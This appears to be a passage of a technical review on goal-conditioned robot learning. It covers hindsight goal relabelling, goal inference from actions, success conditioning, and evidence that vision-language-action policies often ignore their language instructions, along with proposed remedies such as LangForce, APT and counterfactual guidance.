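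Zhou and colleagues attribute the zeros to memorisation, because the older methods fitted the training data closely and did badly on validation data. They may be right about these tasks, which demand precision. But the zeros on every simulated task are weak evidence about goal conditioning in general, because Play-LMP's design did well on the tasks its inventors built it for, and the new data consisted of 950 demonstrations of each task rather than free play.

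Most of Hyper-GoalNet's advantage over C-BeT on making coffee, the one task analysed in detail, seems to come from the shaped image representation, not from the generated weights. Without the shaping, Hyper-GoalNet's success rate fell from 77% to 31%. With the same shaping, C-BeT's rose from 55% to 69%. The remaining gap of 8 points is about 1.6 standard errors, if the 150 trials behind each figure were independent.

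Unlike a switch, a hypernetwork doesn't guarantee that the goal affects the policy. It receives the current image as well as the goal, and it could generate the same weights for every goal. The simulated tests would hardly reveal this, because each environment has only one task and the researchers didn't ask for different outcomes from the same starting scene. They do report that unfamiliar goals can make the generated policy behave erratically.

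### Running the policy backwards

All these tests give the policy a goal and watch what it does. One can also go the other way, by showing the policy someone's actions and calculating which goal fits them best. If a goal-conditioned policy has stored how people act when they want different things, Bayes' rule turns it into a detector of goals:

p(g | s, a) ∝ p(g) · Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ, g)

Here s and a are the observed states and actions, and p(g) is the prior probability of each goal. The physics of the scene drops out of the formula because an action's result doesn't depend on what the person wanted.

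Suppose the goal is equally likely to be the drawer or the button, and at each of three steps the policy gives the observed action a probability of 0.7 under "drawer" and 0.3 under "button". The products are 0.7³ = 0.343 and 0.3³ = 0.027, so the probability that the goal is the drawer is 0.343/0.370, or about 93%. If the probabilities were reversed for one of the three actions, it would be 70%. A policy that ignores its goal gives each action the same probability under both goals, so the probability of the drawer stays at 50% no matter how many actions are observed.

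The calculation needs no new robot trials, and it uses every step of a recording instead of only its success or failure. It also relates to how strongly training encourages the learner to use the goal. In the example, the conditional mutual information between action and goal is 0.12 bits per action.

As with a swap test, passing doesn't prove that the policy represents intent, because a stored movement for "drawer" would also be enough to identify the drawer. To rule this out, the demonstrator would have to do something that no stored movement matches, such as approaching a drawer in a new position.

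Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026) tested a similar idea in *GRAIL*. They trained a separate imitation policy for each candidate goal, so no policy had a goal input that it could ignore. They identified the goal of a new, partly observed movement by choosing the policy whose predicted actions had the smallest average squared error. If the goals are equally likely and actions follow the same normal distribution around each policy's prediction, this method chooses the same goal as Bayes' rule, but it doesn't give a probability.

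The work on GRAIL focuses mainly on people who don't act optimally. In a small grid world, a simulated walker had two possible destinations and several equally short routes to each. It always went north first to reach one and east first to reach the other. Given only the first 20% to 40% of the walk, all three versions of GRAIL identified every destination. A rival method, GRAQL, which compares the walker with a policy learned by trial and error, had an F1 score between 0.3 and 0.5, where 1 is perfect. Both destinations were equally plausible under GRAQL because it had no information about the walker's habits.

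When the walker added needless turns to every step, the version based on behaviour cloning scored 0.84 and GRAQL scored 0.57, with six candidate destinations and 30% of the walk visible. When the walker took clean shortest paths, GRAQL did better, by 0.87 to 0.79. The scores varied considerably between runs. Imitation thus helps most when the demonstrator has consistent quirks. In the experiment with two destinations, however, the first move already revealed the destination, so a lookup table from moves to destinations would have done as well. Elhadad and colleagues assume a short, known list of goals and leave a single policy that accepts any goal to future work.

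*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach, 2025) uses a single goal-conditioned policy. The policy learns without demonstrations, by practising in a simulator on goals it generates itself. A second network learns to infer goals from movements by training on the policy's attempts, whose goals are known. Given one demonstration, the system infers the goal and runs the policy with that goal. If the policy had ignored its goals during practice, its movements would carry no information about them, and the second network could not learn to infer them.

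Wantlin and colleagues' method addresses a problem with the simple product that arises when the demonstrator plans ahead. The state in which a person spends the most time need not be the one they want. For example, someone might take a six-hour flight to attend a three-hour wedding. The formula for the probability of a goal therefore includes a correction for how easy that goal is to reach. They prove that their training objective recovers the right distribution over goals if demonstrators pursue goals nearly optimally, with some randomness.

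In simulated tasks with a reaching arm, a pushing arm and a four-legged walker, the system earned a larger share of the demonstrator's reward than two alternatives. One alternative copied the action from the most similar moment of the demonstration and earned less than 20% in the more complex environments.

The demonstrators in the goal-reaching tests were policies rather than people. They had been trained with a closely related algorithm to reach specified goals, so they fit the method's assumptions unusually well. They could also reach every goal and stay there, and the system did well even when it took the last state of the demonstration as the goal. A demonstrator who reached for a block and knocked it over would be a harder case, because the last state would not be the intended goal.

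## Goals relabelled in hindsight: outcome in place of intention

Relabelling human play works fairly well because people usually bring about what they are trying to do. But one can relabel any recording, even one of an untrained robot moving at random. The label then describes where the robot ended up, even if nobody wanted it there.

Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, built a method on such recordings called goal-conditioned supervised learning, or GCSL. The learner, usually called the agent, produces its own demonstrations by repeating a loop:

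1. Assign a goal and run the current policy for T steps with that goal as its input.
2. Relabel the recording. For each step t and each later step t + h, store the state sₜ, the action aₜ and, as the goal, the state sₜ₊ₕ.
3. Train the policy by behaviour cloning on everything stored so far, so that it gives aₜ a high probability in state sₜ with goal sₜ₊ₕ.
4. Start again with the new policy.

An attempt lasts 50 steps in their tests, so one recording yields 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 training examples.

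The assigned goal is the closest thing this agent has to an intention. The software records that goal, but relabelling replaces it with the outcome. GCSL therefore makes it possible to compare a policy that acted on an assigned goal with one trained only on outcomes, which recordings of human play do not allow.

Ghosh and colleagues claim that every trajectory is a successful demonstration for the state it ends in, however poorly it did at its assigned goal. This depends on their definition of success, which is being at the goal on the last step, regardless of detours. In a deterministic world, where the same action in the same state always has the same result, the claim is true because repeating the actions leads to the same place. For such worlds, they prove that the policy that best fits the relabelled data also has the best chance of reaching its goals, provided the data cover every action.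 When outcomes are partly random, they prove only that training raises a lower bound on the success rate.

GCSL was tested on five simulated tasks: moving between rooms, pushing an object, opening a door, turning an object with a robotic hand, and landing a spacecraft in the game Lunar Lander. It was compared with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, and TD3-HER, which also relabels goals but learns to estimate how well each action serves each goal. GCSL beat both by a large margin at pushing and with the robotic hand, and by a small one at Lunar Lander. It did slightly worse than PPO at opening the door. GCSL learned much more slowly when all its data came from one fixed policy instead of from repeated rounds of the loop.

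### Averaging over goals

Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, worked out which policy this training produces. By Bayes' rule, a network that fits the relabelled data perfectly has

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

Here β(a | s) is how often the agent took action a in state s, whatever its assigned goal, and P(g | s, a) is the probability that outcome g follows. The formula has the same form as the one for turn commands at a junction, but with relabelled goals the fraction measures how likely each action is to lead to the outcome instead of reflecting the drivers' purposes.

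The agent's purposes survive only in β, as an average. If c is the assigned goal, then

β(a | s) = Σ_c β(a | s, c) · p(c | s)

The policy after relabelling is the average of the policies for all goals, with each action reweighted by how likely it is to lead to the given goal. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this reweighting never makes the policy worse than the average. But the average can be much worse than the separate policies for each goal, because it discards information about which goal each action served.

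A single choice between two actions shows the damage. Action 1 leads to A with probability 0.6 and otherwise to B, and action 2 does the reverse. The agent gets A and B as goals equally often and always picks the better action, so it succeeds 60% of the time.

Over all its runs, the agent uses each action half the time. Of the runs that end in A, 60% used action 1. The other 40% used action 2, and in those the agent was heading for B and missed. Relabelling turns them into demonstrations of how to reach A. The cloned policy therefore picks action 1 for goal A only 60% of the time, and its success rate is

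0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Choosing at random would give 0.50. More data would not help, because the calculation already assumes a perfect fit. Repeating the loop doesn't help either, because the new policy still uses each action half the time on average, so the next round ends at 0.52 again.

Always taking the policy's most probable action, as GCSL does when it collects data, restores the 60% here. But if nine out of ten assigned goals are A, 36% of all runs reach B through action 1 and only 6% through action 2. Given goal B, the cloned policy then picks action 1 six times out of seven, so its most probable action is wrong. If each round trains only on the latest runs, action 2 becomes rarer every time and eventually disappears. The relabelling loop has then turned an agent that followed its goals perfectly into a policy that takes action 1 whatever its goal.

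Eysenbach and colleagues' own example also has one state and two equally likely goals. The return falls by about 13%, the same proportion as the fall from 0.60 to 0.52, but the figure depends on the odds one chooses. They ran an experiment on a small grid where one of two goals came up nine times as often as the other. Relabelling led to near-optimal routes to the common goal but not to the rare one.

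### When averaging is harmless, and a repair

If action 1 always led to A, every run that ended in A would have used action 1, and the reweighting would undo the averaging completely. When each action leads to its usual result with probability p, relabelling lowers the success rate from p to p² + (1 − p)². The rate falls only to 0.98 when p = 0.99, and to 0.82 when p = 0.9.

Eysenbach and colleagues list other harmless cases. If the agent visits different states when pursuing different goals, the learner has no actions to average across goals. If all the goals require similar actions, pooling the data helps because each estimate rests on more examples. Averaging is harmful when different goals require different actions in the same states.

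Their repair is to train another policy π_N(a | s) on the same runs without any goal, and to use it to divide the average out again:

π̃(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s, g) · π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s)

In the example with equally frequent goals, the ratio for goal A is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for action 1 and 0.8 for action 2. Multiplying these ratios by the original policy, which always chose action 1 for A, brings the success rate back to 0.60. If the original policy had chosen the better action only 60% of the time, one round would raise that to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.32), or about 69%.

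The factor β(a | s, g) is the agent's earlier behaviour when g was its assigned goal. The repair therefore restores the information that relabelling removed, and it isn't available for recordings of human play.

On the five tasks Ghosh and colleagues used, the repair gave a median improvement of only 3%. Eysenbach and colleagues then skewed the data. The median improvement was 149% when 95% of the recorded actions were deliberately poor, and 62% when the goals came from a narrower range. They suggest that the original tasks were accidentally easy because their goals and actions were spread so evenly.

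### Luck credited as purpose

The runs that aimed for B and reached A did so by luck, but relabelling treats them as skilled attempts at A. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe the same problem in policies whose goal is a score. Such a policy learns from past runs which actions went with high scores, and the user then asks it for a high score.

In their gambling example, one of three actions always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time and loses so heavily otherwise that it averages −2.5. The recorded agent chose among the three actions at random. Of the runs that paid exactly 1, two thirds took the safe action and one third gambled and won. A policy that clones these runs gambles a third of the time when someone asks it for a score of 1, and earns

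⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17

The original recordings include the losing gambles, but these have a different label, so they don't count against gambling when the request is for 1.

Paster and colleagues prove a precise condition under which such a policy can reach a goal every time. Knowing that a recorded run reached the goal must not change the probabilities of the environment's responses to the agent's actions. The goal of winning a gamble fails this condition, because every run labelled "won" had a favourable draw.

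They propose labelling each run with the average score of all runs in which the agent behaved similarly, instead of its own score. A network learns to group runs by how the agent acted, regardless of how chance events turned out. A run in which the agent gambled and won would then be labelled −2.5. This is arguably closer than the actual result to what a sensible gambler could have been aiming for, although it still isn't a record of anybody's aim. With these labels, the policy scored 1.0 in the gambling task and 0.81 in the puzzle game 2048, where the maximum for both is 1.0. The same kind of policy trained on actual scores got −0.02 and 0.57.

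Paster and colleagues point out that most standard benchmarks for learning from recordings involve little or no randomness, which hides the problem. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) show in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that the GCSL loop does not converge to the best policy in a wide class of environments with randomness. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* that it does converge to the best policy in deterministic environments. They also show that the result stays close to the best when there is very little randomness, under some extra conditions if the loop runs indefinitely. In one of their examples with more randomness, a slight change in the probabilities makes the success rate jump.

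### Relabelling an expert

In *Goal-conditioned Imitation Learning*, Ding, Phielipp and colleagues (2019) relabelled an expert's demonstrations instead of the agent's own attempts. If the expert goes from one room to another through a doorway, the recording shows how to reach the far room, but Ding and colleagues also use it as a demonstration of how to reach the doorway. They argue that the expert would have taken the same steps to the doorway if it had been the goal.

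The argument holds if the expert always takes the fastest route, because any stretch of a fastest route is itself the fastest way between its two ends. The new label is then correct even if the expert never cared about the doorway. Relabelling an untrained agent's wandering has no such justification. Its path to the doorway might include three circuits of the room. (People at play fall somewhere in between, since they act on purpose but don't always take the fastest route.)

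With 20 demonstrations per task, relabelling improved behaviour cloning on all four simulated tasks, including stacking two blocks. In the task with four connected rooms, the policy trained without relabelling failed to reach many places that the expert had passed through on the way to somewhere else.

Ding and colleagues then made the expert worse by replacing some of its actions with random ones (40% to 50% in three of the tasks) and, in most tasks, adding noise to the rest. These demonstrations barely helped a learner that copied their actions, but they still helped one that was rewarded for steps resembling the expert's. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of relabelling, because the noise corrupts the copied actions as well as violating the assumption about fastest routes.

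Zhang and Stadie (2022) give a clearer warning about copying self-generated data in *Understanding Hindsight Goal Relabeling from a Divergence Minimization Perspective*. They describe relabelling as the agent pretending afterwards that it had intended whatever it reached. Their learner already estimated how many steps from the goal it would be after each action, and adding behaviour cloning on its relabelled attempts made it worse. Cloning helped only when they restricted it to actions that the learner estimated would bring it closer to the goal. An expert's demonstrations need much less filtering because the expert has already rejected most of the useless actions.

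### Learning from the goal that was missed

If the agent keeps its assigned goal, it can also learn that an attempt failed. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) add this to GCSL in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* and call the result GCSL-NF, for negative feedback. Their network estimates the probability that an action will lead to a given goal. It trains on every run twice. When the goal is the state the run reached, the target is 1, as in ordinary relabelling. When the goal is the assigned one, the target is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close the final state came to it. A separate network learns this closeness from the number of steps between states in the recordings, so nobody has to define a distance.

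In the two-action example, the assigned-goal part alone would correct the error. When the agent takes action 1 for goal A, the target is 1 in 60% of runs and 0 in the other 40%, so the estimate settles at 0.6, the true success rate. Relabelled examples contain only successes, so they can show which actions were common among them but not how often an action fails.

Zhang and colleagues compared the two parts in a simulated navigation task with an obstacle in the middle. A policy trained only on relabelled successes got stuck, one trained only on the assigned goals improved slowly, and one trained on both did best.

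In another test, the researchers biased the policy before training by teaching it to move right. Ordinary GCSL never recovered, because its runs ended on the right and relabelling turned them into successes for goals on the right. This strengthened the bias, much as action 1 came to dominate in the example with unequal goals. GCSL-NF recovered almost completely. It also returned to its earlier performance after the researchers switched all the goals to the opposite room without notice, while GCSL remained the weakest method throughout.

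The assigned goal may not be necessary for escaping such a bias. Contrastive GCRL, a rival method, also recovered from it without using the assigned goal. It takes its negative examples from states in other runs. However, it did not fully recover from the switch of rooms. The experiments are also mostly small two-dimensional tasks, and in one of them GCSL-NF barely improved when 7.5% of its actions were replaced with random ones.

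The idea extends to every goal on a list. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, point out that a walk to the supermarket that passes the dentist is a success for "walk to the dentist" and a failure for "walk to the office". After each step, their network updates its estimates for every goal, with up to 512 goals in a video game. The method needs a program that can check which goals each new state satisfies.

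### Imitating success at a single goal

Averaging over goals does no harm if there is only one goal. The method is then to record many attempts and imitate the successful ones. Developers of language models often do this by generating many answers and training on the good ones. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) identifies the optimisation problem that one round of this solves exactly, which is to maximise the improvement, to a first approximation, while limiting the χ² divergence of the new policy from the old one. This divergence heavily penalises giving much probability to actions that were rare before.

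The data determine the limit automatically, through a quantity Russo calls action-influence. In a given state, this is the variance of the success rate across actions, divided by the square of its mean. The relative improvement, the distance moved and the action-influence are all equal.

The two-action example can serve as a check. For an agent that picks either action half the time and has A as its only goal, the actions' success rates are 0.6 and 0.4, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The action-influence is (0.1/0.5)² = 0.04, so success should rise by 4%, from 0.50 to 0.52, which matches the earlier result. Relabelling improves on the average policy, as Russo's theorem requires, but 0.52 is still below the original agent's 0.60.

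One round of imitating successes can achieve very little. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, and the agent starts by choosing between them at random. One round raises the success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005, which is 1% of the possible gain.

Russo left open whether repeating success conditioning eventually finds the best policy. Brun and Sun (2026) prove in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* that it does for a broad class of problems, including ones with chance, but only among actions that the first policy sometimes took, because an action that never occurs in the recordings can't appear among the successes.

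For a single decision, each round multiplies the odds of one action over another by the ratio of their success rates. In the two-action example with only goal A, the ratio is 1.5, and after ten rounds the policy picks action 1 about 98% of the time. With alternating goals and relabelling, the policy kept picking action 1 60% of the time, however many rounds it ran. In Russo's example the ratio is only 1.02, so reaching 99% takes about 230 rounds.

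These guarantees require "success" to mean what the user cares about. In the gambling example, cloning the runs that paid exactly 1 raises the chance of being paid 1 from 0.5 to 0.83, so the method improves on its criterion. The average payment is still negative because the criterion doesn't measure the size of the losses. Similarly, Russo shows that a fairly high score threshold can speed up learning, but a very high one favours options that usually score badly and occasionally score extremely well.

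### Opposite aims, identical recordings

A small change to the two-action example shows how little a relabelled policy can learn about intent. Suppose another agent, also with equally frequent goals, always picks the worse action, choosing action 2 when its goal is A and action 1 when its goal is B. It succeeds 40% of the time. Over many runs, it also uses each action half the time, and each action leads to A and B at the same rates as before. After relabelling, its recordings are therefore statistically identical to those of the agent that always chose the better action.

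Training on either set of recordings therefore produces the same policy, which succeeds 52% of the time, worse than one of the agents and better than the other. The policy can't represent what either agent was trying to do, because its training data are the same for opposite aims.

The policy still responds to its goal, favouring action 1 when given goal A and action 2 when given goal B. If the actions were more reliable, it would easily pass a swap test. But it is limited as a way to infer an agent's goal. Running it backwards from action 2 gives B a probability of 60%, although the goal is certainly B for the agent that chooses well and certainly A for the other agent.

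Real demonstrators seldom pick the worse action on purpose. When they are competent and the world is predictable, they mostly achieve what they intended, so a policy conditioned on outcomes will act much like one that models their intent. This similarity depends on the demonstrators' skill. The policies differ when the outcome isn't what the demonstrator intended, as when a driver finds no gap in the traffic or an operator knocks over a cup, and the relabelled data don't show which recordings those are.

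## Language instructions that a robot can do without

Unlike a relabelled goal, an instruction such as "put the bowl on the stove" usually describes what the operator was trying to do, even when the attempt goes wrong, because the operator gets the task before starting. But robot datasets have many recordings of one task in each scene, so the learner can often identify the task from the image alone.

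### How VLAs learn from recordings

Developers make a VLA by training a pretrained vision-language model (VLM) on robot recordings using behaviour cloning, with the instruction as an extra input. The policy usually predicts a short sequence of movements at once.

One way to get movements out of such a model is to have it predict them as it predicts text. *CAST* (Glossop, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the range of possible movements into bins and adds 128 tokens for the bins to the vocabulary of PaliGemma, a VLM with 3 billion parameters.

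Other VLAs, including π₀ and NVIDIA's GR00T, attach a second network called an action expert, which takes the VLM's internal features C and outputs continuous movements. A common training method is flow matching. It mixes a recorded movement a₁ with random noise a₀ to get aₜ = (1 − t)a₀ + t·a₁, and trains the network v to

minimise ‖v(aₜ, t, C) − (a₁ − a₀)‖²

The network learns the direction from noise to a recorded movement. At test time, it starts from fresh noise and follows the direction it predicts in small steps. Different noise can lead to different movements, so at a fork this kind of policy can take either road instead of averaging the two.

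Both methods reward only a match with the recorded movement. Xu and colleagues point out that a recording with T frames contains T images and T actions but only one instruction. The VLM also starts training with some knowledge of language, whereas the action expert normally starts from random weights.

LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, has four suites of ten tasks, and the suites differ in how much the instruction adds to what the scene shows. In the Object, Spatial and Long suites, each scene has one task, so the scene is enough to identify it. Each Object task has its own arrangement of objects, while the Spatial tasks all have the same goal and differ only in where things start. In the Goal suite, all ten tasks share one scene, so only the instruction identifies the task.

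*Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) measures this redundancy with a classifier that predicts the instruction from one randomly chosen frame. Its predictions had very little uncertainty on LIBERO and much more on a pick-and-place dataset designed for the study. A random frame can come from the middle of a movement, when the arm's position indicates the task, so the LIBERO figure probably overstates how much the first image reveals.

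### Policies that never received an instruction

Lian and colleagues trained the same kind of VLA with and without instructions. On RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark in which a humanoid robot performs 24 tabletop tasks, the version without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and the version with them 47.8%. With 50 trials per task, this difference is about 1.5 standard errors.

The differences for particular groups of tasks were larger than the average difference. On the four tasks that involve moving an object off a plate, the success rate was 42.0% without instructions and 58.5% with them. On the six tasks that end with closing a cabinet, drawer or microwave, the rate was slightly higher without instructions, at 54.0% compared with 50.3%.

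On LIBERO, the version without instructions came close to the version with them on three suites, succeeding 90.2% of the time against 97.8% on Spatial, 99.6% against 98.8% on Object, and 86.0% against 92.0% on Long. On Goal, the version with instructions succeeded 97.4% of the time and the version without them 9.8%, about the same as the 10% a policy would score by always doing the same one of the ten tasks.

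Lian and colleagues also trained both versions on recordings of real robots in varied surroundings. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The first is about 60% higher, so the instructions did help to predict the movements, though the researchers call the two losses comparable. In SimplerEnv, a simulator with similar tasks, the version without instructions almost never succeeded, while the version with them had a success rate of 55.2%.

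Lian and colleagues conclude that standard VLAs often ignore language and use a "vision shortcut", choosing the task from the picture. But like the earlier tests of language models on partial input, the LIBERO and RoboCasa results show only that the rest of the input is enough for most of these tasks. A policy trained with instructions could still be using them.

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, came closer to measuring how much policies use instructions. They took policies trained with instructions and deleted the instruction at test time. The table gives success rates on LIBERO.

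| Policy | Input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Image and words | 97.6% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Image only | 83.2% | 98.2% | 10.0% | 85.0% |
| π₀.₅ | Image and words | 98.8% | 98.2% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| π₀.₅ | Image only | 68.2% | 56.6% | 10.2% | 71.6% |
| π₀ | Image and words | 96.8% | 98.8% | 95.8% | 85.2% |
| π₀ | Image only | 28.0% | 26.8% | 3.4% | 15.6% |

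On the Object suite, Lian's policy did perfectly well without ever receiving an instruction, but π₀'success rate fell by nearly three quarters when the instruction was removed. Either π₀ had come to depend on an input the task didn't require, or the unfamiliar empty instruction disrupted its behavior. OpenVLA-OFT lost almost nothing, so the same redundant data led to quite different policies.

### Asking for something else in the same scene

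Fang and colleagues also built a swap test, LIBERO-CF, which keeps LIBERO's scenes but uses instructions for 50 other feasible tasks, such as picking up an object that had only been in the background. They recorded whether the gripper touched the requested object, whether the robot completed the requested task, and whether it completed the scene's original task instead.

| Policy | Touched requested object | Completed request | Completed original task |
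|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π₀ | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π₀.₅ | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

This is direct evidence that the scene often overrides the words. When the researchers removed the original task's object from the Spatial scenes, the three policies touched the requested object 64.4% of the time on average, up from 39.0%. They could evidently act on many of the requests but had been drawn to the familiar object. (Some of the increase may be due to there being fewer wrong objects to touch.)

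The policies had little or no practice at these tasks in these scenes, so some failures may reflect missing skills. The instruction swaps in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) include a better control. In the Goal suite, where the policy had practised all ten tasks in the same scene, OpenVLA-OFT completed the newly requested task in 97% of trials. In the Object suite, it completed the requested task in at most 1% of trials and the scene's original task in at least 97%, and replacing the instruction with gibberish made no difference.

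A single policy trained on all four suites obeyed the swapped instruction 98% of the time in the Goal scene and never in the Object scenes. A general statement that a VLA does or doesn't follow language can therefore be wrong simply because the same network may use its instruction in one scene and ignore it in another.

π₀.₅ responded differently to the Object scenes. It completed the requested task in 28% of trials, the original task in 30% and neither in 42%. The instruction had enough influence to disrupt the usual behaviour but often not enough to replace it.

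These results fit the information bound, since OpenVLA-OFT followed the instructions only where they added information. Xie and Alanwar tested whether redundancy causes a policy to ignore instructions. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on the Goal suite with a coloured square painted in the corner of every training image, one colour per task. The image now identified the task, as the layout does in the Object suite, so the policy could have ignored the instructions.

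Training with squares did not make the policy follow them over the instruction. When the two disagreed, the policy obeyed the instruction 92% of the time, against 93% for a policy trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it performed the square's task in 7% to 8% of trials. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the model could already connect words to actions before fine-tuning, so little error remained for the square to reduce. They add that the vision network already represents layout, which could explain why the policy relies mainly on layout in the Object suite.

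The experiment tested only one model, with about 15,000 steps of a light form of fine-tuning, but it is still evidence against the strong claim that redundant instructions must lose their influence.

*APT* reports results on LIBERO-PRO, another variant of LIBERO. LIBERO-PRO either swaps the positions of objects and keeps the instruction, or keeps the scene and names a different object in the instruction. OpenVLA and π₀ scored 0% on both kinds of change in all four suites.

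Xu and colleagues interpret the zero success rates as a collapse into visual shortcuts. A success rate alone can't confirm that, because a policy that reached for the right object and dropped it would also score zero. In Fang's Spatial scenes, π₀ touched the requested object in 70.9% of trials but completed only 34.4% of the requests. The failures after objects were moved show that the policies couldn't adapt a familiar task to a new layout. They don't concern language directly, since the instruction was the same as in training.

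### Rewarding movements that reveal the instruction

LangForce is Lian and colleagues' attempt to strengthen language without new recordings. It starts from a rearrangement of the identity given earlier for turn commands. For a movement a, an image o and an instruction c,

log p(a | o, c) − log p(a | o) = log p(c | o, a) − log p(c | o)

The right-hand side is large if someone watching the movement could guess the instruction much better than someone who saw only the scene. In a scene with ten equally common tasks, a movement that identifies the task scores 0 − log₂(1/10) ≈ 3.3 bits. In a scene with one task, any recorded movement scores 0. The quantity therefore gives the learner no incentive to use the instruction in one-task scenes, which cause the problem, and can increase its use of language only in scenes recorded with more than one task.

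To put this into practice, LangForce adds 64 learned tokens, called queries, between the VLM and the action expert. Each token in the VLM can use only the tokens before it. Training arranges the input in two orders:

- With the image first, then the queries, then the instruction, the queries can use only the image. The action expert learns what people usually do in such a scene.
- With the image first, then the instruction, then the queries, the queries can use both. This is the policy that controls the robot.

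The total loss is 0.7 times the second order's action error, plus 0.3 times the first order's, minus 0.1 times a language term. The language term compares how well the VLM predicts the instruction using the first order's queries and how well it predicts the instruction from the image alone.

This term is only a loose substitute for the formula. It doesn't include the recorded movement, so it doesn't measure whether the robot's movement reveals what someone asked for. The network computes the queries in the first order from the image, so they can't contain information about the instruction that the image lacks. The term may still encourage the model to keep features that distinguish tasks.

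On SimplerEnv, LangForce raised success from 55.2% to 66.5%. Adding the queries alone gave 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the new training method. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. A real arm trained on 100 recordings of each of four vegetables in one scene succeeded in 97 of 120 trials, up from 71. These gains are useful, but success rates don't show how much of the improvement came from closer attention to the words.

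Lian and colleagues offer more direct evidence from the Goal suite. Given only the image, the LangForce model predicted the instruction less well than the ordinary VLA, with an average loss of 9.47 nats per token against 8.51 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They argue that LangForce had kept an appropriate uncertainty about the task. But if ten instructions are equally likely, the uncertainty is only ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats for the whole sentence. Both models' losses were far higher, so the figures are mainly evidence that neither predicted the instructions well.

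### Learning to move before learning the words

APT's remedy begins with training without language. Xu and colleagues argue that a random start favours a policy based on the scene alone, so they want the action expert to start from trained weights. They add that errors from an untrained expert alter the VLM and damage what it has learned about language.

APT therefore trains in two stages:

1. The VLM stays fixed, and half of the action expert's layers learn to predict movements from images. A mask hides the words.
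2. The researchers insert the other half of the layers between the trained ones, remove the mask and train the whole action expert with instructions. In one version, the VLM also trains at this stage.

The action expert receives features from several depths of the VLM. At each layer, a learned number between 0 and 1 scales their contribution, so language can gradually take effect without overwriting the movements learned in the first stage.

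The first stage deliberately produces a policy like Lian's vision-only one. The clearest test of whether the second stage then makes good use of the words is a pick-and-place benchmark with randomised layouts, where the robot can't infer the instruction from the scene. With the same architecture, and the VLM trained in both cases, adding the first stage raised success from 88% to 98% for familiar objects and from 56% to 84% for unfamiliar ones. Protecting the VLM from the action expert's errors, without the first stage, gave only 90% and 58%.

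The table shows the LIBERO-PRO results, averaged over the four suites.

| Policy | Objects moved | Different object named |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% |
| π₀ | 0% | 0% |
| π₀.₅ | 21% | 1% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% |
| APT, VLM fixed | 20% | 18% |
| APT, VLM also trained | 27% | 28% |

LangForce did much better than π₀.₅ when the instruction changed but worse when the objects moved. Xu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off and suggest that tying movements closely to words may suppress the visual cues a robot needs to find objects in new places.

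The explanation is plausible but untested. LangForce and π₀.₅ use different VLMs and were trained differently, and the comparison leaves out the base model that LangForce modifies. That model might also have done badly when objects moved. APT's scores suggest that a policy can improve at both, although even its better version failed in more than 70% of trials.

On a real arm, APT also succeeded in more pick-and-place trials than π₀.₅, 90 of 110 compared with 63. The gap was widest when one prompt described two tasks. π₀.₅ nearly always failed these trials, typically by continuing the first task and trying to put everything in the storage box, but it handled the same tasks well when given the instructions one at a time.

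### Amplifying the instruction while the robot runs

Fang and colleagues leave the trained policy alone and change how the robot uses its output. Their method, counterfactual action guidance, computes one movement with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_without + ω(a_with − a_without)

Suppose the policy moves the arm 10 cm to the left when given only the image, but 2 cm to the left when also given the words "pick up the cup on the right". The words have shifted the movement 8 cm to the right. With ω = 1.5, the shift becomes 12 cm, so the arm moves 2 cm to the right. If the two movements were identical, changing ω would have no effect, so the method works only if the policy already responds somewhat to the words.

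For guidance, the action predicted without an instruction can come from the same VLA with its instruction deleted or from a separate policy trained only on images. With the separate policy, π₀.₅ touched the requested object in 46.3% of LIBERO-CF trials, up from 30.8%, and completed the requested task in 21.7%, up from 13.2%. It completed the original task in 36.2% of trials, down from 60.9%. Guidance therefore reduced completion of the original task by 24.7 percentage points but increased completion of the requested task by only 8.5.

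OpenVLA-OFT, which had responded least to language, gained little, completing only 2.1% of requests even with ω = 3. The method also takes about 1.7 times as long per prediction and nearly twice the memory when it uses a separate image-only policy.

A common way to prepare a model for such guidance is to delete its instruction at random during training, so that one network learns to act with and without it. Even with guidance, π₀.₅ trained this way touched the requested object in only 9.5% of the Spatial trials, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary policy. Fang and colleagues explain that the deletions weakened the influence of language by giving the policy more practice at acting on the picture alone.

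### Several tasks in one scene

All these methods work around a shortage of ambiguous scenes in the recordings, and Lian and colleagues themselves call collecting such scenes the fundamental solution. *HapTile* (2026), a dataset of robot recordings with touch data, follows this approach. Each task has two possible target states, and operators record both from the same starting conditions, so only the instruction shows which one they were aiming for.

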